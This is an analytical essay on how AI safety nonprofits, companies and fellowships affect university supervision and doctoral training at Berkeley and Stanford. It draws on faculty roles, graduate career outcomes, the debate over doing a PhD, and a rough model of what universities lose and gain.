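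Steinhardt now does some of his supervising off campus. He and Sarah Schwettmann mentor MATS fellows through Transluce, on projects such as making AI judges for Docent more reliable and improving search through long transcripts. A Berkeley student could have done similar work for a thesis, so Berkeley may be losing supervision that the field as a whole still gets.

### Russell, Song and Dragan

Stuart Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. He has kept his professorship and an endowed chair, and in 2022 he became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research laboratory, introduced 37 graduating doctoral students. Russell co-advised two of them: Niklas Lauffer, who worked on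 AI safety, and Hanlin Zhu, who studied how language models reason.

Russell had many demands on his time well before the association existed. According to CHAI's *Progress Report*, he gave "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" in the year to April 2023. In the same period, CHAI's students published 32 papers, and four students finished doctorates. A well-staffed center can keep producing research while a famous professor is busy elsewhere, which can happen even if he hasn't founded an organization.

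Dawn Song has remained a Berkeley professor since co-founding Virtue AI. In autumn 2024 she taught a Berkeley course on AI agents and opened it to anyone online, so her teaching reached more people in the company's first year. She also appears to be taking students. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 class of fellows includes Samyak Jain, a doctoral student whose advisors it lists as Song and Russell.

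Anca Dragan is the clearest case of a professor reducing her university work. Dragan, who had been a Berkeley professor for eight years, announced in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that she was taking leave to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She explained that AI was becoming more capable and that it was time for her to work on alignment in industry as well.

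CHAI still lists Dragan among its faculty, but this is weak evidence of what she does there because the page seems out of date. It also says that a Berkeley psychologist "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, an automated summary of a news report, reports that Dragan continues to spend time on her Berkeley laboratory. She and Dan Klein co-advised Jessy Lin's 2026 thesis, *Collaborative Language Agents*, and ML Anthology lists two 2025 papers that she wrote with Steinhardt and others. Leaves of absence normally last a year or two, and Dragan has led the DeepMind group since early 2024, so Berkeley may have agreed to a longer arrangement.

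Klein may have covered part of Dragan's absence, but shared supervision is common at Berkeley. Of the 48 theses on the 2026 list, 18 had two advisors. More notably, Russell also advises both Ye and Jain, the newest known students of Steinhardt and Song. This gives them someone to turn to when a founder is busy, but it also puts more of the work on Russell, who finished his doctorate in 1986.

### Do companies take more time than nonprofits?

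| | Outside role | Type of organization | Sign of less university work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Chief executive, Transluce | Nonprofit | None clear yet |
| Russell | President, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Nonprofit | None |
| Song | Co-founder, Virtue AI | Company | None |
| Dragan | Head of safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | Company | Announced leave |

How much of a professor's time a university loses seems to depend more on the professor's outside job than on the organization's legal form. Song can advise Virtue AI while other people manage it, because she is not its chief executive. Steinhardt runs a nonprofit day to day, which probably takes more time than Song's role does. Dragan has a management job at a company with thousands of employees and needed leave to do it.

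Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher but not a professor, is a fifth case. He had earlier founded BERI, a nonprofit, but according to his CHAI biography, he is part-time because he spends most of his time as chief executive of a company, Encultured AI.

Unlike most nonprofits, companies can pay a professor several times a university salary, often partly in shares that the professor receives only after staying for several years. This makes returning to campus more expensive. Transluce, a nonprofit, pays high salaries but offers no shares, so its employees have no financial reason to delay leaving until shares vest.

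Dragan's case therefore fits the usual worry about industry, and Steinhardt's mostly doesn't. Nothing about four professors can establish an average.

### What happened when AI professors left for industry

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, covers AI professors who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. When Gofman and Jin first released their results in 2019, they had found 221 such professors in the United States and Canada. Of these, 153 left their universities and 68, nearly a third, kept part-time university posts.

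Gofman and Jin then linked these departures to AI startup founders, using where and when each founder had attended university. Graduates of universities that had lost more AI professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for professors who had tenure, taught at top universities or worked on deep learning, the use of large neural networks. The data best fit the explanation that students learned less about AI after the professors left.

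The main difficulty is that professors don't leave at random. A technology company might open an office near a university and hire both its professors and the students who would otherwise have started companies. The number of startups would then fall even if teaching were no worse. Gofman and Jin tested for this kind of shock to a city or university and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their results. Their study still measures only one outcome, and a university could produce fewer founders but just as much open research, or the reverse.

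Their data also stop in 2018, before any of the spinouts existed and before companies were competing for experts on language models. The Berkeley records from 2025 and 2026 are more recent, but they cover only a few people and have no comparison group.

Part of the finding should apply to safety nonprofits, because a student whose advisor leaves loses the same weekly meeting whether the advisor goes to Google or to Transluce. Steinhardt also has the characteristics that mattered in the study, since he has tenure at a top university and works on neural networks.

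The study applies less well to safety nonprofits in other ways. A professor who joins a company may stop publishing much of the work, while Transluce releases its tools for anyone to use, including students. The study also counts how many students start companies, and few people would judge a safety professor by that. Running a nonprofit in the same city as the university, while still having students there, is a much smaller break than leaving entirely.

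The number of absences is small, but so is the number of safety professors. Suppose Berkeley had five professors who regularly supervised safety theses, each with the same number of students. If one were fully away and another worked half time, the university would lose $1.5/5$, or 30%, of that supervision unless colleagues made it up. In a computer science division with over 50 professors, the same absences would amount to less than 3%. A university could therefore have enough AI faculty overall but too few advisors for safety students.

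### The case for dual posts

Defenders of dual posts argue that a professor's outside organization benefits the university. The organization can pay for computing and engineers that a grant would not cover, and it gives students problems from real AI systems and colleagues who have worked on those systems. In their view, the professor spends fewer hours on campus, but those hours are more valuable.

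Steinhardt's papers show that universities shared in some of his research. Transluce's study of investigator models had several university authors. Another 2025 paper, on building rigorous tests of AI agents, had 26 authors, including Steinhardt, Schwettmann, Percy Liang of Stanford, and Matei Zaharia and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. It is much less clear whether Transluce's money or computers reached any Berkeley student, since co-authorship alone doesn't show that.

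Some of the work would arguably never have happened on campus, so the university did not lose it. This argument is convincing for the assessment at OpenAI, because a doctoral student needs results that can be published in full. It is also convincing for Transluce's support for Docent's users, because a research group is badly suited to maintaining software for customers.

The argument is weaker for Transluce's interpretability research, which Steinhardt began at Berkeley and which a university group could have afforded. Pan's most recent paper with Steinhardt, *LatentQA*, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Transluce studies a similar subject, so Berkeley students can evidently still do this kind of research.

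Dragan made a similar case in her talk, noting that some of her former students were by then professors at universities including MIT and Princeton, with alignment groups of their own. Berkeley may have less of her time, but universities as a whole have more people teaching what she taught. However, training those students took her eight years of full-time supervision, and a professor on leave doesn't train new students at the same rate.

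### Have the universities hired replacements?

Steinhardt and Dragan both still appear as Berkeley faculty, so there may be no vacancy to fill. This is a drawback of dual posts. A department can argue for a new hire in the same subject when a professor resigns, but a professor who is half absent still occupies the post. Any salary saved is more likely to pay for a temporary lecturer, who normally can't supervise doctoral students.

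Berkeley has hired in subjects close to AI safety. Two of CHAI's affiliated professors, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, are assistant professors who joined Berkeley after 2022. Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and was due to take doctoral students from fall 2025. Chang uses AI to study human behavior and public health. Their work bears on whether AI benefits people, but neither could replace Steinhardt as an adviser for a student who wanted to study deception in language models. Pierson also came from Cornell, so her move left a vacancy there.

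Jason Lee, an associate professor in the same two departments as Steinhardt, is the closest match on paper. In *Jason D. Lee*, he lists his previous jobs as research scientist at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Princeton. His move shows that AI researchers also go from companies to universities. But he is best known for machine learning theory, and a department that wanted a theorist would have had reason to hire him regardless of what Steinhardt was doing.

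Stanford's safety center lists 22 directors and affiliated faculty, eight of them assistant professors of some kind. Diyi Yang and Sanmi Koyejo both joined Stanford's computer science department in 2022, from Georgia Tech and Illinois. Azalia Mirhoseini came to Stanford after working at Google and Anthropic. Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, another professor on the list, have since co-founded Virtue AI with Song, so new faculty can take on outside roles as quickly as older ones.

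The center defines safety broadly, however. Its directors include two professors of aeronautics, and at least four of its graduate students work on navigation on or around the Moon. Only a handful of students list AI alignment or the safety of language models as their subject. The center doesn't list Liang. Counting everyone it names would overstate how many professors could take over a student from Steinhardt or Dragan, though some who could don't use the word "alignment".

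## Whether universities lose safety students, and what they get back

Doctoral students, unlike professors, are expected to leave after they finish, so a university loses something only when a graduate who would have become a professor goes elsewhere, or when someone who would have enrolled takes a fellowship or job instead.

### Where CHAI's doctoral students went

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists 15 former doctoral students and their jobs. The table adds five people: Scott Emmons, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate; two graduates from CHAI's 2023 progress report; and two of Stuart Russell's students who finished in 2026.

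| Latest known job | Left by 2021 | Left in 2022 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| AI safety nonprofit | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI company | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Other company | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Two of the five people at nonprofits are at FAR.AI, and the Center for AI Safety, MATS and METR have one each. Four of the eight at AI companies are at Google DeepMind, three are at OpenAI and one is at Meta. CHAI gives no leaving date for Daniel Filan of MATS, but MATS began only in late 2021, so he is in the later column.

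Some of these jobs may be out of date, since CHAI still lists both 2026 graduates as students. The count also misses a few people. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reported roughly 25 doctoral students at the center, and about 21 of them appear in the table or on CHAI's current student list.

First jobs looked more academic. The 2022 report and CHAI's next one list nine doctoral students who finished between July 2020 and April 2023. Five went to universities, three to companies and one, Adam Gleave, to a nonprofit. (The 2022 report also counts someone who was actually a postdoc.) But three of the five who went to universities took temporary postdocs, and two of those three have since left academia. Vael Gates left Stanford for FAR.AI, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert left Cornell Tech to run a company called Hortus AI.

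The four people who left most recently, in 2024 and 2026, all went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One of them, Sam Toyer, works on OpenAI's model safety team. The sample is small, but companies now look like a bigger competitor for these students than the nonprofits do.

Too little is public about Jacob Steinhardt's group to make a similar count. Dan Hendrycks, whom he co-advised, is already in the table. BAIR's showcase of 2026 graduates includes none of Steinhardt's students, although Alexander Pan finished a thesis under him that year.

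### Would they have become professors?

Most new AI PhD graduates leave universities anyway. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2024) found that 71% of those in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia. In 2011 the two shares were about equal.

Berkeley's own figures are similar. Of the 37 graduates in BAIR's showcase, 23 said what they would do next. Eighteen were going to companies or startups and five to universities, and one of those five would also work at Amazon. None named a safety nonprofit, although several had studied subjects close to the work of Transluce and FAR.AI. For example, Lisa Dunlap, who audited generative models, went to Anthropic, and Yigit Efe Erginbas, who worked partly on interpretability, went to a trading firm.

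Of CHAI's 20 former students, ten are in industry and five are at universities. If they had followed the national pattern, about 14 would be in industry and four at universities. This suggests that the nonprofits mostly took people who would otherwise have gone to companies. With only 20 people, though, the 25% share at universities has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and students who choose CHAI may already be more academic than most.

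The evidence from individual cases is mixed. FAR.AI took Gates from a university job, but Gleave might as easily have gone to a company as become a professor. Michael Dennis, who worked with Gleave on the attacks on simulated robots and is also in CHAI's 2023 list of graduates, went to DeepMind.

Losing a future professor matters more than losing one researcher, because professors train others. CHAI (2020) announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell was going to MIT. He is now an associate professor there and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. One of his former students at MIT, Julian Yocum, started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Dorsa Sadigh, another Berkeley graduate, became a professor at Stanford and supervised Erdem Bıyık, who then went to Berkeley as a postdoc and now teaches at the University of Southern California. Gleave and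 Hendrycks also train researchers, but their organizations can't make those researchers professors without a university's help.

### People who never start or finish

Two of the five people at nonprofits, Filan and Lawrence Chan, may not have finished their degrees. CHAI still describes both as doctoral students. Chan worked at Redwood Research and then joined METR's team in January 2023.

People who never start a doctorate are much harder to count, because no university has a record of them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of several fellowships and found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. The study covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Its author relied on AI tools and quick personal judgments, and called the results directional. The study also can't show how many alumni had planned to take a doctorate.

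Someone who takes a fellowship meaning only to postpone a doctorate could end up not doing one. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave and his co-authors point out that starting a doctorate straight after college feels like getting richer, while leaving a job for one means a large pay cut. MATS's extension pays well above Berkeley's rate for a half-time graduate researcher.

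When a strong candidate doesn't apply, the university usually gives the place to someone else. Leading computer science departments reject far more applicants than they admit, and the number they admit depends mainly on professors' time and money. The university therefore loses the difference between the two candidates, which could be large if the first wanted to study AI safety and the second doesn't.

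CHAI may be taking on fewer doctoral students. Its student list includes twelve who started between 2020 and 2022, but only six who started between 2023 and 2025. The list omits at least two newer students whom Russell co-advises, Yaowen Ye and Samyak Jain, so the real drop is probably smaller. The rising cost of graduate researchers could explain the drop at least as well as competition from fellowships.

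### The case for a doctorate

According to his website, Adam Gleave argued in March 2024 that a doctorate should be the default training for people who want to become research leads. Research leads come up with ideas, choose the best ones and decide what to do when the results arrive, which he thought takes about five years to learn.

His main reason was feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell right away whether it is promising. A student who brings a mentor one idea a week would get about 26 judgments in the time it takes to finish one six-month project alone. The student also hears the mentor's reasons and can compare them with those of other professors and postdocs.

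He thought the alternatives were usually worse for this purpose:

- Independent researchers set their own direction but rarely get enough of a mentor's time. Gleave thought most people need at least an hour every other week.
- Research engineers learn to run experiments faster than doctoral students do, but they mostly carry out other people's ideas.
- Nonprofits such as Redwood, Apollo and METR often have fixed agendas and fairly junior staff, who may not be good mentors.

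Gleave didn't recommend a doctorate for everyone. He advised people who want to excel at running experiments to join a good engineering team, and he thought the degree was of limited use for management or communications. He also warned that it does little to teach students which results matter for safety, unless the people around them care about safety.

One commenter objected that many doctorates teach bad methods, unclear writing and sometimes fraud, and that without a good advisor almost any other job would be better preparation. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors but thought the conclusion went too far, because students also learn from classmates, postdocs and reviewers. He said a doctorate drills students in simple habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting the uncertainty. He added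 that these habits are often missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither a doctorate nor close supervision.

Another objection was that graduate students have notoriously poor mental health. Gleave had enjoyed his own doctorate but didn't think others could conclude much from that. He suggested trying academic research first, for example as a research assistant. He also suspected that much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself, so people doing independent research would feel it too.

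### Is there still time for one?

The hardest objection is that AI may transform the world before a student can graduate. Gleave accepted that a doctorate looks unattractive to someone who expects this within five years. He wrote that someone who expects it within ten years would still have about five after graduating to contribute. A commenter replied that "within ten years" includes next year, so the graduate may have no time at all. Someone else answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate made a person's research three times as good, it could be worth doing that research for half as long.

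A simple model shows when that trade works. Suppose the yearly risk that further research comes too late is constant, and there is an even chance that this happens within $h$ years. The chance that there is still time after a five-year degree is $S = 2^{-5/h}$. Someone who starts work at once produces one unit of useful research a year. A student produces $r$ units a year during the degree and $q$ afterward. The two choices are equally good when

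$$r(1-S) + qS = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1-r(1-S)}{S}.$$

The table gives the productivity $q$ that a graduate would need:

| Even chance of being too late within | No useful research during the degree | Half as much as a full-time researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |

A threefold improvement would justify the degree in the first two rows but not in the last. The student's topic also matters. As another commenter pointed out, someone who works on AI safety throughout the doctorate gives up much less than someone who is only acquiring skills.

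Both sides have a stronger case in 2026. Employers told MATS that the skills Gleave had in mind, supervising others and developing original ideas, were scarce or becoming more valuable. But AI has also improved quickly. According to the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, from a FAR.AI event, models did little better than guessing in 2023 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and had reached the level of human experts by January 2025. That took less than two years, about a third of the time Berkeley allows for a doctorate.

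A student who took Gleave's advice and enrolled at Berkeley in autumn 2024 would finish around the end of 2029, so nobody can yet judge the advice by its results. A doctorate still looks reasonable for someone with an offer from a group that already works on AI safety, but it is much harder to justify as preparation alone, especially since AI might learn to generate good research ideas before the student does.

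### Free computing

The spinouts also give universities something back. The largest measured return is the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, which opened in February 2023 and is free for AI safety researchers. By November, about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and written 32 papers, according to Center for AI Safety (2023). In a survey of users, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it sped up their work significantly.

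These answers are plausible because computing costs do keep university groups from running large experiments. But "not possible at its current scope" is a weaker claim than "not possible," since a group without the cluster might have tested a smaller model and still published a useful paper. In its survey, BERI asked the harder question of whether a project would have happened at all, and got a much lower figure.

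If the survey answers applied equally to all 32 papers, about 22 would have needed the cluster to take the form they did. The center's figures don't separate university users from others. People who get free computing have a reason to praise it, and the survey leaves out anyone who asked for access and didn't get it.

### Grants, workshops and joint research

FAR.AI's $12 million grant program could be worth more to universities than the cluster, depending on who receives the money. A half-time graduate researcher at Berkeley costs about $70,000 a year. If university groups received half of the money and spent it all on students, it would pay for about 86 years of doctoral research. But Open Philanthropy supplies the money and has often funded university groups directly, so universities might have received some of it without FAR.AI.

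The Center for AI Safety helped start a $20 million fund for safety research at the National Science Foundation, whose grants go mostly to universities. At about $70,000 per student per year, and ignoring overhead, the fund would pay for about 286 years of student research. It is hard to know how much credit the center deserves for money that the government distributes.

FAR.AI holds workshops to interest established machine learning researchers in AI safety. *What's New at FAR.AI* reports that it held two in 2023, with about 150 participants in total. The larger one was in New Orleans just before NeurIPS, when many academics were already in town, and was meant to help them find research topics and collaborators. FAR.AI was still running these workshops in 2025. Attendance is a weak measure of what they achieve, because a professor may attend one and change nothing about their work.

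The Center for AI Safety had similar aims for its events in 2023. It helped organize social gatherings at ICML and NeurIPS that drew roughly 300 researchers each. It also brought together 20 legal scholars and policy specialists for three days, some of whom later formed a consortium of law professors interested in AI safety. The philosophers it hosted that year started three workshops at philosophy conferences and a special issue of a journal, which received over 30 papers. These later projects are better signs of a lasting effect, since academics continued the work themselves.

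Former students also keep working with their old groups. CHAI's 2023 report lists three projects that Gleave and Russell worked on together in the year after FAR.AI began. One was the attack on KataGo, and another was a software library of reliable imitation learning algorithms, the kind of engineering that BERI had said academics had little reason to do.

Fellowships can lead people into doctorates as well as away from them. MATS's headline figures for alumni don't count doctoral students separately, but at least three of CHAI's doctoral students, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, were interns there first. In a few months of research, someone can learn that they like it and get a reference from a professor.

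### A rough tally

A survey of the cluster's users can't show whether universities gain or lose overall, because it reaches only people who benefited and leaves out anyone who chose a fellowship over a doctorate. A rough tally of gains and losses can at least show which missing fact would matter most.

The unit is one year of a doctoral student's research on AI safety, at any university. MATS takes about 300 fellows a year. Let $n$ be the share who would otherwise have spent five years on a safety doctorate, minus the share who start one because of MATS. Let $f$ be how much the student who takes the empty place contributes to safety research, compared with the person who went elsewhere. Each year's fellows then cost universities

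$$300 \times n \times 5 \times (1-f) \text{ student-years}.$$

With $n$ at 10% and $f$ at 80%, the loss is 30 student-years.

Suppose the cluster supports 63 projects a year, 70% of them need it, and each of those gains the equivalent of a quarter of a student-year. Universities would then gain 11 student-years. Half of FAR.AI's grant money, spread over four years, would add another 21. In total, universities would get back 32 student-years, two more than they lose.

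Apart from the project count, the survey answer, the number of fellows and the size of the grant program, these inputs are guesses. The near tie therefore means very little. It is more useful to change one guess at a time:

| Assumption | Middle value | Range | Universities' net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the replacement student contributes | 80% | 50%–100% | −43 to +32 |
| Net share of fellows kept from a safety doctorate | 10% | 0%–20% | −28 to +32 |
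| Share of FAR.AI's grants that goes to universities | 50% | 0%–100% | −19 to +24 |
| Student-years gained per project that needs the cluster | 0.25 | 0–0.5 | −9 to +13 |

The result depends most on who replaces the missing students. Without replacements, universities would lose 150 student-years from 30 missing students, far more than they get back from the cluster and the grants. If each place goes to someone just as good who also works on AI safety, the loss disappears. With different ranges, the share of fellows could matter most, but both uncertainties about missing students would still matter more than the uncertainty about the cluster, which is the only item with a user survey.

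The tally leaves out the workshops, because attendance can't sensibly be converted into student-years, and the National Science Foundation fund, because it is very unclear how much credit the center deserves for it. It also leaves out graduates who might have become professors.

Universities could measure the main unknown themselves by asking applicants who turn down a doctoral offer whether they are going to a fellowship, a nonprofit or a company. A few years later, they could compare those people's research with that of the students who took their places. This would miss anyone who never applied. MATS could cover some of them by asking new fellows whether they had planned to do a doctorate, and two years later whether they had started one.
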